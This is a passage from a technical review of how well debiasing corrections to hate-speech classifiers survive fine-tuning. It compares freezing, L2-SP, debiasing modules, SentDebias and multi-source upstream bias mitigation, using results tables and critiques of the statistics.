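If fine-tuning erodes the correction, one remedy is to freeze the debiased encoder and train only the new classification layer. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) does this with image classifiers because fine-tuning the whole network on biased photos could bring the bias back.

Jin and colleagues tried freezing and a milder method called L2-SP, which adds a penalty for moving away from the starting weights:

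loss = ℓ + β‖**w** − **w**₀‖²

Here **w**₀ holds the encoder's weights at the start of the target stage, and **w** holds their current values. With β = 1, moving one weight by 0.1 and another by 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If β is zero, this is standard fine-tuning, and a very large β nearly freezes the encoder.

| Transfer and measure | Vanilla | UBM, standard fine-tuning | UBM, L2-SP | UBM, frozen encoder |
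|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront to Gab, F1 (higher is better) | 49.60 | 49.94 | 49.31 | 45.42 |
| Stormfront to Gab, in-domain FPRD (lower is better) | 46.43 | 42.71 | 47.03 | 37.71 |
| Stormfront to Gab, IPTTS FPRD (lower is better) | 20.01 | 12.23 | 14.24 | 7.82 |
| Stormfront to Gab, NYT accuracy (higher is better) | 72.08 | 75.34 | 71.88 | 84.45 |
| Gab to Stormfront, F1 (higher is better) | 53.74 | 56.43 | 55.80 | 47.32 |
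| Gab to Stormfront, in-domain FPRD (lower is better) | 18.09 | 18.03 | 19.75 | 25.02 |
| Gab to Stormfront, IPTTS FPRD (lower is better) | 11.51 | 6.86 | 6.72 | 8.24 |
| Gab to Stormfront, NYT accuracy (higher is better) | 73.06 | 81.18 | 80.42 | 64.60 |
| FDCL to DWMW, accuracy (higher is better) | 91.46 | 91.20 | 91.38 | 83.25 |
| FDCL to DWMW, BROD accuracy (higher is better) | 78.77 | 81.24 | 79.95 | 64.80 |

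Freezing worked fairly well in the transfer from Stormfront to Gab, raising the retained share on the template sentences from 49% to 77%. F1 fell by 4.5 points but was still two points above that of direct debiasing. On real Gab posts, FPRD fell by five points. However, judging from the F1 scores, the overall false positive rate rose from about 15% to 18%, so roughly half of that drop comes from more false positives on other posts.

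In the other two transfers, freezing the encoder made the results much worse. With the Gab encoder frozen, the Stormfront classifier wrongly flagged 35% of the newspaper passages, compared with 19% after standard fine-tuning and 27% for the vanilla model. On DWMW, the frozen model flagged about 7,000 of the 20,000 tweets in African American English, up from 3,750.

Jin and colleagues suggest that freezing the encoder reduces its "expressive power", so the model learns simple but spurious correlations. F1 or accuracy fell in all three transfers, which suggests that the frozen encoders lacked information the new task needed. Because training could adjust only the new layer, that layer may have had to rely on crude signals, including group names.

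On DWMW, though, the frozen classifier may be less accurate overall. Because the cut-off makes the two error rates equal, an accuracy of 83% implies that it flags about 17% of harmless DWMW tweets, compared with 9% after standard fine-tuning. False positives on African American English also nearly doubled, so there is no clear sign that they rose more for this dialect than for other text. On Stormfront, a general decline in accuracy doesn't fully explain the result, because FPRD subtracts the overall false positive rate and still rose by seven points.

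A lack of expressive power also doesn't explain why freezing helped in the transfer from Stormfront to Gab. The outcome may depend on what remained in the encoder after the source stage, since freezing preserves any remaining bias as well as the correction. Salman and colleagues planted a bias in an image classifier by adding a yellow square to some photos of dogs. They then fine-tuned the classifier on new photos in which the square appeared equally often in every class. This removed the bias when all layers could change, but not when only the last layer could. Probing Jin and colleagues' frozen encoders for group names might show whether leftover bias was the problem.

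L2-SP made little difference. From Stormfront to Gab, it scored worse on all three bias measures than both standard fine-tuning and freezing, which is odd because it lets the encoder change less than standard fine-tuning does but more than freezing does. Chance is a likely explanation, since the gaps from standard fine-tuning are close to or smaller than the variation between runs. Jin and colleagues tried values of β from 0.000001 to 100 and also concluded that L2-SP made little difference.

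One weakness of L2-SP is that it penalizes movement in every direction equally. A small change that makes the encoder rely on "Muslim" again incurs very little penalty, far less than a large change unrelated to group names.

### Debiasing modules

A developer can also put the correction in a small set of extra parameters and freeze them. Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, added a small module called an adapter to each of BERT's twelve layers. They used counterfactual data augmentation for gender to train only the adapters, which have about 885,000 parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million.

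They then fine-tuned the whole model, adapters included, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After 10,000 training examples, the model was still much fairer than ordinary BERT. After 25,000, it was only slightly fairer. For comparison, the Stormfront training set has about 7,900 sentences and the Gab set about 22,800 posts, but the task and the bias are too different to assume that the same numbers apply.

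Lauscher and colleagues tried to prevent this "fairness forgetting" by freezing both BERT and the debiasing adapters and training a second set of adapters for the new task. They tested the models on sentence pairs whose correct label is "neutral", such as a woman buying a car and a physician buying a car. Ordinary BERT labeled 1% of these pairs correctly, compared with 13% for the fully fine-tuned model with debiasing adapters and 56% for the frozen version. Accuracy on the ordinary task fell from 84.1% to 81.3%.

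This is a large improvement, but the experiments didn't include a frozen BERT with only the task adapters, so some of the gain could come from training fewer parameters rather than from preserving the debiasing.

Agarwal and colleagues applied the idea to hate speech, but they froze the debiased module and let the rest of BERT change during target fine-tuning. They tried four kinds of module, each about 1% of the size of BERT: adapters; prompt tuning, which adds trained vectors to the input; LoRA, which adds small matrices to the model's existing ones; and sparse fine-tuning, which changes only a few selected weights. They trained each module on Gab text, then fine-tuned BERT on either Gab or LHC, the large collection of tweets.

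| Frozen module | Gab F1 | Gab in-domain FPRD | Gab IPTTS FPRD | LHC F1 | LHC in-domain FPRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.76 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 91.06 | 0.34 |
| Adapters | 67.39 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 91.47 | 0.33 |
| Prompt tuning | 67.15 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 91.20 | 0.34 |
| LoRA | 66.91 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 91.18 | 0.32 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 65.06 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 91.63 | 0.31 |

When both stages used Gab, every module reduced the gap on real posts. Prompt tuning nearly halved it but lowered F1 by 1.6 points. On the template sentences, LoRA and sparse fine-tuning increased the bias. On LHC, the modules barely changed the in-domain gap, which was already small.

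The gender results were also mixed. Prompt tuning raised the share of correct "neutral" answers from 2% to 21% after a change of task, but the other modules left it at 1% or 2%. The modules may have helped so unevenly partly by chance and partly because freezing 1% of the parameters can't stop the other 99% from learning a shortcut in the target data.

### Debiasing again on the target data

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) advises developers to debias at every stage of fine-tuning and deployment. Jin and colleagues tested a version of this approach by applying explanation regularization to the target data as well as the source data.

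| Transfer and measure | Direct debiasing only | Plain transfer, then target debiasing | UBM, then target debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront to Gab, F1 (higher is better) | 43.37 ± 1.8 | 45.25 ± 2.2 | 44.92 ± 2.0 |
| Stormfront to Gab, in-domain FPRD (lower is better) | 29.29 ± 1.2 | 29.91 ± 1.9 | 28.85 ± 2.1 |
| Stormfront to Gab, IPTTS FPRD (lower is better) | 4.20 ± 1.6 | 5.01 ± 1.3 | 3.36 ± 1.2 |
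| Stormfront to Gab, NYT accuracy (higher is better) | 81.22 ± 11 | 86.15 ± 2.9 | 89.33 ± 1.2 |
| Gab to Stormfront, F1 (higher is better) | 51.53 ± 1.8 | 52.18 ± 1.3 | 53.58 ± 1.4 |
| Gab to Stormfront, in-domain FPRD (lower is better) | 13.43 ± 1.5 | 13.12 ± 1.1 | 16.07 ± 1.3 |
| Gab to Stormfront, IPTTS FPRD (lower is better) | 3.80 ± 0.4 | 4.35 ± 0.3 | 4.53 ± 0.9 |
| Gab to Stormfront, NYT accuracy (higher is better) | 83.73 ± 8.0 | 80.54 ± 2.0 | 82.59 ± 1.4 |

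When an encoder trained on Stormfront was fine-tuned on Gab, debiasing at both stages gave the best result on all three bias measures. On the template sentences, it scored 3.36, compared with 4.20 for direct debiasing alone. From Gab to Stormfront, debiasing at both stages was slightly worse than direct debiasing on all three measures, scoring 4.53 on the templates compared with 3.80. Both template differences are less than one point and could be due to chance.

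Adding target debiasing to UBM made a much bigger difference. On Gab, it cut the template score from 12.23 to 3.36 and the gap on real posts from 42.71 to 28.85, while F1 fell by five points. A developer who can debias on the target data therefore gains little fairness by also starting with a debiased encoder. The combined models scored about two F1 points higher than direct debiasing alone, but on Gab, plain transfer followed by target debiasing gave the same improvement.

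## Bias in the new dataset against bias in the starting model

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, debiasing on the target data reduced bias much more than starting from a debiased encoder did. This fits a rival account, in which the target data determine most of a classifier's bias and correcting the starting model achieves little. The main evidence for that account comes from *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022). Steed and colleagues altered a general language model before any fine-tuning, whereas UBM corrects a model during a first round of fine-tuning on hate speech, so "upstream" in the title does not refer to UBM's kind of correction.

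### The bias transfer hypothesis

Language models absorb stereotypes from their pretraining text, such as the association of "nurse" with "she". The bias transfer hypothesis is that these stereotypes cause unfair decisions after the model is fine-tuned for a task. A weaker version is that the pretrained model mostly determines how unfair the decisions are. If either version is true, a company could correct a language model once and make every classifier built on it fairer.

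Steed and colleagues tested the hypothesis with RoBERTa-base on two tasks. The first, BiasBios, was to predict which of 28 occupations a person had, using more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed. The second was to label just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages as toxic or not. For this task, they measured bias against 50 terms for people of particular genders, races, ethnicities, sexualities and religions.

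They measured bias before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they measured occupation bias by comparing the probabilities RoBERTa gave "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse", after adjusting for each pronoun's probability with the occupation hidden. They measured bias for identity terms by having RoBERTa fill the blank in sentences such as "my gay friend is ___" and using a second model to rate how negative its 20 most likely words were.

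After fine-tuning, bias on the biographies was the true positive rate for women divided by that for men. Bias on the comments was the false positive rate for a term divided by the overall rate. If a classifier flags 20% of harmless comments containing "gay" and 5% of all harmless comments, the ratio is 4. (The formula that Steed and colleagues print for this ratio describes toxic comments labelled harmless, which are false negatives. Their text consistently describes false positives, so the formula is probably a misprint. Baksi and colleagues reprint it.)

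### Altering the language model

The most drastic change was to skip pretraining and start from random weights. A milder one was to add random noise to the word embeddings. Both changes remove stereotypes, so they should change the final classifier's bias if the hypothesis is true, though neither is a practical way to make a model fairer.

The third change was SentDebias, a debiasing method that Liang and colleagues published in 2020. It starts from sentences that differ only in a word such as "he" or "she" and finds the few directions in which the model's representations of them differ most. These directions span the "bias subspace". The method then subtracts the part of each representation that lies in that subspace:

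ĥ = h − γ Σ ⟨h, v_j⟩ v_j

Here *h* is the original representation, the *v_j* are perpendicular directions of length 1, and ⟨*h*, *v_j*⟩ is how far *h* extends along *v_j*. Suppose there is one direction, *v* = (0.6, 0.8), and a word has the representation *h* = (2, 1). Then ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. With γ = 1, the standard setting, the result is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *v*.

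Steed and colleagues also tried much larger values of γ, which overshoot. With γ = 50, the remaining component points in the opposite direction and is 49 times as large as the original.

The table shows how closely the pattern of bias across occupations or terms matched that of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. A correlation of 1 means the patterns matched perfectly. The lower rows show changes to the target data.

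| Change | Biographies | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise in the embeddings | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise in the embeddings | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.96 | – |
| Target data with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation | 0.94 | – |
| Target data without toxic comments that mention the terms | – | 0.99 |
| Target data without any comments that mention the terms | – | 0.93 |
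| No pretraining, and no comments that mention the terms | – | 0.09 |

The biographies give strong evidence against the hypothesis. A model with random weights has no stereotypes, yet after fine-tuning it showed almost the same gender bias as the pretrained model, so the biographies alone were enough to produce the bias. SentDebias didn't help. At every debiasing strength, the classifier correctly identified male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female surgeons.

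A high correlation doesn't by itself show that bias stayed the same size. If a change halved every occupation's bias on the logarithmic scale that Steed and colleagues use, the correlation would still be 1. The surgeon figure is therefore more informative. SentDebias also left many stereotypes in place. It narrowed the gaps in the pronoun test, but even at γ = 50 the gaps before and after correlated at 0.87.

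Steed and colleagues report SentDebias results only for the biographies, even in the appendix. For toxicity, their evidence that changing the language model has little effect comes entirely from noise and random weights, so it doesn't show how well a real debiasing method would work.

The toxicity results are also less clear-cut. Adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the median bias across the 50 terms, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew. Part of the change could reflect worse classifiers, since accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.1% with uniform noise, 80.4% with Gaussian noise and 67.4% without pretraining. Only about a tenth of comments in this kind of Wikipedia data are toxic, so labelling every comment harmless would score about 90%.

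### How much the target data explain

In the ordinary model, terms with more negative associations before fine-tuning tended to have more false positives afterwards, with a correlation of 0.59. This is consistent with bias transfer, but the target data could produce the same correlation, because people use "gay" as an insult both on the web pages used for pretraining and in Wikipedia discussions.

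To separate the two, Steed and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor goes with the outcome when the other is held constant. In simplified form, it is

log(false positive ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × negative sentiment + β₂ × toxic share + other factors

Negative sentiment is the bias before fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Toxic share is the proportion of toxic comments among those in the target data that mention the term. The other factors include how common the term is and which test sentence was used to measure the sentiment.

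A toxic share ten percentage points higher went with a 6.3% higher false positive rate. A rise of 0.1 in negative sentiment, which is one standard deviation, went with a 3.7% higher rate. These figures come from pooling several versions of the pretrained model, and the separate results are less one-sided:

| Version of RoBERTa | Coefficient for negative sentiment (β₁) | Coefficient for toxic share (β₂) |
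|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.591 | 0.650 |
| With noise | 0.255 | 0.556 |
| Trained without some or all comments that mention the terms | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| All pretrained versions pooled | 0.376 | 0.626 |
| No pretraining | 0.029 | 0.425 |

For the unmodified model, the one a developer would use, the same changes are associated with increases of about 6.5% for toxic share and 5.9% for negative sentiment. The difference between the two is much smaller than the statistical uncertainty. The pooled estimate for sentiment is lower because over half of the pooled data come from models with noise in their embeddings, and this noise weakens the link between the measured associations and the classifier's behaviour.

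The comparison between the two coefficients also depends on their units. Ten percentage points is a small difference in toxic share. In Zhang and colleagues' count of Wikipedia comments, the toxic share for "gay" was about 48 points above the overall figure. At the pooled rate, a difference that large corresponds to a false positive rate about 35% higher. So for the worst-affected terms, the target data can matter much more than the sentiment measure, even though the two coefficients are similar.

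Steed and colleagues conclude that the target data explain most of the variation in bias after fine-tuning. On the biographies, the stereotype measure alone explains 3% of the variation, and adding the share of women in each occupation raises this to 50%. On the comments, negative sentiment alone explains about 7%, and adding the toxic share raises this to 29%. The target data are the better predictor on both, but most of the variation on the comments remains unexplained.

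Another limitation of the toxicity regression is that its 315 rows appear to be 45 terms repeated for seven test sentences, so the rows are not independent and the reported standard errors understate the uncertainty. A check with another measure of stereotypes used one row for each of the 50 terms. In that check, toxic share was still a significant predictor (coefficient 0.624), but the stereotype measure was not (0.292).

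### Changing the target data

A regression across terms can't show what would happen if a developer changed the data. Steed and colleagues tested whether toxic comments that mention identity terms such as "gay" cause the bias against those terms, by removing increasing proportions of these comments from the data. In pretrained models, the pattern of bias across terms was almost unchanged even after they had removed all of them, with a correlation of 0.99. Removing every comment that mentioned a term, toxic or not, didn't noticeably reduce bias either.

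They suggest that RoBERTa had already learned from the web that people use "gay" as an insult. Their classifier labelled a text consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic. If fine-tuning trains a model to label insults as toxic, the model can give the same label to a word it already associates with insults, even when that word never appears in the new data.

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that bias depends only on the target data. When the model started from random weights, removing all mentions of the terms did eliminate the usual pattern of bias, because the model had nowhere else to learn it from. But a few mentions in the target data were enough to bring the pattern back.

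Steed and colleagues also tried dropping biographies until each occupation had as many women as men, but the classifier's bias barely changed. The wording of men's and women's biographies still differed.

Baksi and colleagues repeated much of this work with BERT. Like Steed and colleagues, they found that equalizing the numbers of men and women had little effect on bias. But they also searched BERT's vocabulary for words with representations close to "he" or "she" and deleted the 75 closest words that were common in the biographies. In the pretrained model, this reduced bias for every occupation. They got similar results by projecting each word onto a gender direction and deleting words above a cut-off. This uses the same geometry as SentDebias, but changes the target data instead of the language model.

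The title *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* overstates the paper's results. The experiments altered the language model only with noise or random weights, so they did not test upstream debiasing. On Wikipedia comments, deleting identity terms again reduced bias only in a model without pretraining. The evidence that cleaning the target data helps a pretrained model comes from experiments on gender bias in biographies.

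### A balanced test set for toxicity

In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury and Katsigiannis (2023) tested SentDebias, applied before fine-tuning, on toxic comments. They measured bias by gender, race and religion in BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT). They trained the models on Civil Comments, which an earlier version of the paper calls Jigsaw. The figures here are from the latest version, revised in April 2024.

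Test sets usually contain different kinds of comments about different groups. To compare the groups evenly, Elsafoury and Katsigiannis applied counterfactual data augmentation to the test comments, so that each one also appears with the other groups' names. The balanced set has 55,476 comments, and each group in a category has the same share of toxic comments.

The next table shows the gap in false positive rates between groups on this test set, in percentage points. For the last column, they fine-tuned the models on training comments with the group names swapped in the same way.

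| Bias and model | No debiasing | SentDebias before fine-tuning | Swapped training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, ALBERT | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gender, BERT | 9.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Gender, RoBERTa | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Race, ALBERT | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Race, BERT | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Race, RoBERTa | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Religion, ALBERT | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Religion, BERT | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Religion, RoBERTa | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

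SentDebias widened the gap in five of the nine cases and narrowed it in three. One of those three is doubtful, because the 9.0 for BERT is so far from the other figures that it may be a misprint for 0.9. The results were better for a different measure, the gap between groups in how well the model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, which narrowed in six cases. Only RoBERTa's bias by religion improved on all three of the paper's measures.

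Swapping the names in the training data narrowed the false positive gap in eight cases without reducing accuracy. But the same swapping procedure produced both the training and test sets, which favours this method. On real comments, Wang and colleagues found that similar training widened the false positive gap for race every time. The gaps without debiasing are also small, mostly under two points. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis give a single score for each model, with no measure of variation between runs.

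They also tried generating extra toxic comments to make the proportion of toxic comments in the training data equal across groups. The false positive gap widened in five cases and narrowed in four. Steed and colleagues likewise found that adjusting simple frequencies does little to reduce bias in a pretrained model.

When Elsafoury and Katsigiannis applied SentDebias after fine-tuning instead, the models could no longer distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones. Most of them gave nearly every comment the same label, so the gaps between groups vanished. Applying SentDebias before fine-tuning hardly affected the final accuracy. Fine-tuning apparently lets a model recover from the damage, and it may let the model relearn its biases in the same way.

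Despite these results, Elsafoury and Katsigiannis conclude that stereotypes in the language model affect fairness. They compared several measures of stereotyping with the fairness scores on the balanced test set, and they describe one measure, CrowS-Pairs, as having a consistent positive correlation with unfairness. For RoBERTa, the correlation between CrowS-Pairs scores and the false positive gap was 0.97.

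This is very weak evidence, because each correlation seems to rest on three data points, one each for gender, race and religion. With three points and no real relationship, a correlation stronger than 0.9, positive or negative, occurs about 29% of the time. A correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the nine correlations with CrowS-Pairs does. The relationship is also inconsistent, since two of the three correlations for BERT are negative. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis picked CrowS-Pairs after comparing the measures, which makes a chance result more likely.

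The same problem affects their evidence that the training data matter more, since those correlations also appear to use three data points each. Elsafoury acknowledges in *Thesis Distillation* (2023), a summary of her doctoral research, that most of her correlations between bias in language models and fairness are not statistically significant, and she recommends studying causes instead.

### Embeddings that training cannot change

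SentDebias might fail simply because fine-tuning reverses it. In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) prevented such a reversal by freezing the debiased word embeddings and training a small neural network on top to detect hate speech. The embeddings were static, meaning each word had the same 300 numbers in every sentence, unlike in BERT.

They compared two methods, both based on a bias subspace like the one in SentDebias. Hard debiasing removes that subspace from words that should be neutral, such as "doctor", and makes those words equally distant from words such as "he" and "she". Soft debiasing only reduces the bias, to preserve more of the words' meaning.

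One dataset had 83,077 tweets with the gender and race of their authors, so Sun and colleagues could compare false positives between groups of authors. They tested both methods on three sets of embeddings. In five of the six combinations, debiasing increased the false positive rate for women relative to men. The largest increase had a p-value of 0.07, so these changes could be due to chance, but there was no clear improvement. There was little bias to correct, because most of the original classifiers didn't flag women or non-white authors more often than others.

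The second dataset, 44,671 posts, identified the groups that offensive posts targeted, so Sun and colleagues could measure how often the classifier missed hate against each group. Soft debiasing tended to help minority groups and hard debiasing tended to make things worse, but few of the effects were significant. The exception was that, with one set of embeddings, both methods made the classifier miss more hate against women, relative to men.

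Some measures of bias in the embeddings predicted how often the classifier missed hate against particular groups. When stereotypes in the embeddings weakened, the classifier missed fewer attacks on Asian and Black people relative to white people. The measures did not predict false positives by author, which are closer to the biases that UBM aims to reduce.

A correction can survive training completely and still not make a classifier fairer. Hard debiasing stops "doctor" from being closer to "he" than to "she", but the network can still distinguish "he" from "she" and learn from the labels which appears more often in hateful tweets. Embedding zeroing removes that distinction too, which may be why it reduced false positives in several of Jin and colleagues' experiments.

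### How the findings fit with UBM

The two lines of research tested different corrections. SentDebias removes stereotypes without using hate-speech examples, so the model still has to learn what counts as hate from the target data, and it can learn any misleading shortcuts in that data too. After UBM with explanation regularization, the encoder can already recognize much of the hate speech without relying on group names.

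Steed and colleagues see no conflict with UBM. They briefly mention Jin and colleagues' work and write that their own results "tend to corroborate" it, because they found that fine-tuning can partly overwrite bias from pretraining. For the biographies, they measured stereotypes in the model again after fine-tuning. Once they accounted for the data, the original stereotypes no longer helped to predict the new ones.

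But if fine-tuning on a debiased dataset can overwrite what the model learned before, the next round of fine-tuning on a biased dataset can overwrite the debiasing. Their results therefore support the first stage of UBM and give reason to doubt that its effects will last. They did not test a model that went through both stages.

A plausible explanation for all these findings is that the starting model matters most when the target data provide little evidence. When Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned identity terms, the pretrained model relied on its existing associations with those words. A model can learn the bias from target data that contain many skewed examples, whatever its starting point. This explanation would also fit the transfer from Gab to Stormfront, where UBM's correction appeared on newspaper passages but not on real Stormfront sentences.

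The remaining disagreement is about how much correcting the source model helps when the target data are biased and mention the affected groups often. Steed and colleagues advise developers to concentrate on the quality of the target data and on harms in the setting where they will use the classifier. Jin and colleagues accept that direct debiasing works better but argue that a debiased encoder still helps developers who can't debias their classifiers directly. No study has compared UBM with SentDebias on the same data, or varied the skew of the target data to find when UBM's correction disappears.

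An experiment could do both. Researchers would take four starting models:

- ordinary RoBERTa
- RoBERTa after SentDebias
- RoBERTa fine-tuned on Stormfront without debiasing
- RoBERTa fine-tuned on Stormfront with explanation regularization

They would fine-tune each on several versions of the Gab data, varying how many posts mention a group and what share of those posts are hateful. They would create these versions by selecting or adding real posts, since deleting mentions has little effect on a pretrained model. Every classifier would then label the same newspaper passages and held-out Gab posts.

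If the target data determine the final bias, all four models should be about equally biased on each version of the data. If the two Stormfront models are equally biased but fairer than the others, the benefit comes from extra training on hate speech, not from debiasing. If the regularized Stormfront model is fairer than the unregularized one, UBM's correction survives fine-tuning. If that advantage shrinks as the number of skewed mentions grows, both accounts are partly right, and the experiment would show roughly how much biased data it takes to undo the correction.

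The experiment would need far more runs than the three or six that Jin and colleagues used. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of three points, an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference requires about 17 runs per condition. Four starting models and six versions of the data would therefore require about 400 runs. Steed and colleagues needed four to six hours on one graphics processor to fine-tune a model on either of their datasets, and the Gab dataset is less than a fifth the size of the smaller one, so the experiment would need only modest computing time.

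## Correcting several biases at once

An encoder that no longer treats "Muslim" as a sign of hate may still treat African American English that way. A developer who wants to build several classifiers from one encoder would need both biases corrected, and the second correction could interfere with the first. Jin and colleagues tried three combinations of source datasets to see whether one encoder can carry several corrections into new classifiers.

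### Joint training

In these experiments, the model trains on all the source datasets together. Each dataset has its own classification layer, because "hate" on Gab and "surgeon" in BiasBios are different kinds of answer, but all the datasets share one encoder. The loss adds up their contributions:

loss = Σ over datasets *d* ( classification loss for *d* + debiasing term for *d* )

Gab posts and FDCL tweets go through the same encoder, then through a layer specific to their dataset. For Gab posts, the penalty applies to any of the 25 group identifiers in the post. For FDCL tweets, the model is trained with either the penalty on 50 dialect words or the dialect adversary. Training on both datasets adjusts the shared encoder's weights. After this source stage, Jin and colleagues fine-tune the encoder separately on each target dataset, as before.

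They always used explanation regularization for group identifiers and an adversary for gender, but they tried both methods for dialect, so each combination has two UBM versions that differ only in the dialect method. Plain transfer here means joint training on the same datasets without debiasing.

The datasets range from about 7,900 training sentences for Stormfront to 256,000 biographies for BiasBios. Jin and colleagues don't report how they balanced the datasets during training.

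### Effects on group identifier bias

The first table shows classifiers that end on Gab. The multi-source figures are averages over three runs, and the others over six.

| Source datasets and training | F1 (higher is better) | IPTTS FPRD (lower is better) | In-domain FPRD (lower is better) | NYT accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (vanilla) | 49.60 ± 1.0 | 20.01 ± 5.7 | 46.43 ± 2.5 | 72.08 ± 7.3 |
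| Stormfront, UBM | 49.94 ± 1.0 | 12.23 ± 3.3 | 42.71 ± 3.8 | 75.34 ± 4.8 |
| Stormfront + FDCL, plain transfer | 49.71 ± 0.3 | 12.43 ± 2.5 | 45.84 ± 3.8 | 72.37 ± 7.4 |
| Stormfront + FDCL, UBM with regularization for dialect | 50.21 ± 1.4 | 12.29 ± 2.7 | 47.63 ± 0.7 | 68.44 ± 8.6 |
| Stormfront + FDCL, UBM with an adversary for dialect | 49.89 ± 1.7 | 21.25 ± 2.0 | 47.85 ± 1.2 | 65.78 ± 5.7 |

Adding FDCL to Stormfront seems to have cancelled the benefit of the source debiasing. With regularization on both datasets, the Gab classifier left 68.44% of the newspaper passages unflagged, compared with 75.34% when Stormfront was the only source. The gap on real Gab posts was also larger, at 47.63 points compared with 42.71. Neither difference is statistically significant. The two models tied on the template sentences, but plain transfer from the same pair of datasets did just as well, so there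 is no sign that debiasing helped there.

With an adversary for dialect, UBM's template score rose to 21.25, slightly above the vanilla model's 20.01 and about nine points above the score of the UBM version with regularization. Both versions had the same data and the same penalty on group identifiers, and the difference is too large to be chance, so the dialect method is the likely cause. This is spillover, a change in one bias that results from correcting another.

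Gab and FDCL made a better pair. The next table shows classifiers that end on Stormfront.

| Source datasets and training | F1 (higher is better) | IPTTS FPRD (lower is better) | In-domain FPRD (lower is better) | NYT accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (vanilla) | 53.74 ± 2.8 | 11.51 ± 5.1 | 18.09 ± 2.7 | 73.06 ± 10 |
| Gab, UBM | 56.43 ± 0.6 | 6.86 ± 1.1 | 18.03 ± 2.5 | 81.18 ± 1.1 |
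| Gab + FDCL, plain transfer | 56.78 ± 1.6 | 11.04 ± 0.7 | 14.26 ± 0.8 | 77.06 ± 5.1 |
| Gab + FDCL, UBM with regularization for dialect | 53.87 ± 1.2 | 8.40 ± 1.4 | 15.92 ± 1.2 | 83.71 ± 3.2 |
| Gab + FDCL, UBM with an adversary for dialect | 53.63 ± 0.7 | 8.90 ± 1.6 | 15.52 ± 2.2 | 84.87 ± 1.1 |
| Gab + FDCL + BiasBios, plain transfer | 55.47 ± 0.7 | 12.19 ± 0.7 | 16.74 ± 1.5 | 64.15 ± 6.5 |
| Gab + FDCL + BiasBios, UBM with regularization for dialect | 52.59 ± 0.5 | 9.99 ± 2.8 | 21.17 ± 2.0 | 74.58 ± 4.9 |
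| Gab + FDCL + BiasBios, UBM with an adversary for dialect | 52.85 ± 0.9 | 13.15 ± 3.7 | 18.55 ± 5.8 | 70.00 ± 5.8 |

Regularizing on both Gab and FDCL lowered the template score to 8.40, from 11.04 for plain transfer. This improvement of 2.64 points is just large enough to be significant with three runs. The newspaper score was also better (higher) than with Gab alone. On real Stormfront sentences, though, the debiased models were slightly less fair than plain transfer and lost about three points of F1.

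Each added dataset seems to have weakened the correction on the templates. The retained share is 60% with Gab as the only source, 40% with Gab and FDCL, and 20% with all three. Each change is within the variation between runs, but both are decreases.

The dilution disappears when the fine-tuning data come from one of the source datasets. Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment using half of each dataset for the source stage and the other half for fine-tuning. On Gab's template sentences, UBM scored 10.02 with Gab alone (69% retained), 9.30 with FDCL added (73%) and 9.61 with BiasBios added as well (71%). An encoder trained on three datasets can therefore keep the correction for Gab posts about as well as one trained on Gab alone, even if less of it carries over to Stormfront.

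### Effects on gender bias

Adding BiasBios made training unstable. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the three-source encoder on OntoNotes, the version with regularization for dialect produced degenerate models in five of six runs, with F1 below 46 instead of about 76. In the one successful run, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 4.93 points, compared with 8.04 for the vanilla model, but a single run is too little evidence for an improvement of that size.

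Training went normally for the version with a dialect adversary, which had a gap of 8.67, compared with 9.91 for plain transfer from the same three datasets. The debiasing therefore helped, but the classifier was still no fairer than one trained without the source stage. UBM from BiasBios alone left a gap of 9.27.

### A dialect correction that needs company

Debiasing on half of FDCL had failed when the model was then trained on the other half, but it worked when the source stage also included another dataset. The table gives accuracy on the unlabelled tweets in African American English (BROD), where higher is better.

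| Source datasets | Target | Plain transfer | UBM, regularization for dialect | UBM, adversary for dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDCL | FDCL | 70.35 | 69.29 | 71.11 |
| Stormfront + FDCL | FDCL | 71.12 | 72.17 | 76.55 |
| Gab + FDCL | FDCL | 72.96 | 73.10 | 76.55 |
| Gab + FDCL + BiasBios | FDCL | 72.91 | 72.93 | 75.87 |
| FDCL | DWMW | 78.98 | 80.27 | 81.24 |
| Stormfront + FDCL | DWMW | 81.12 | 80.05 | 81.14 |
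| Gab + FDCL | DWMW | 80.98 | 81.36 | 81.09 |
| Gab + FDCL + BiasBios | DWMW | 80.74 | 81.07 | 81.08 |

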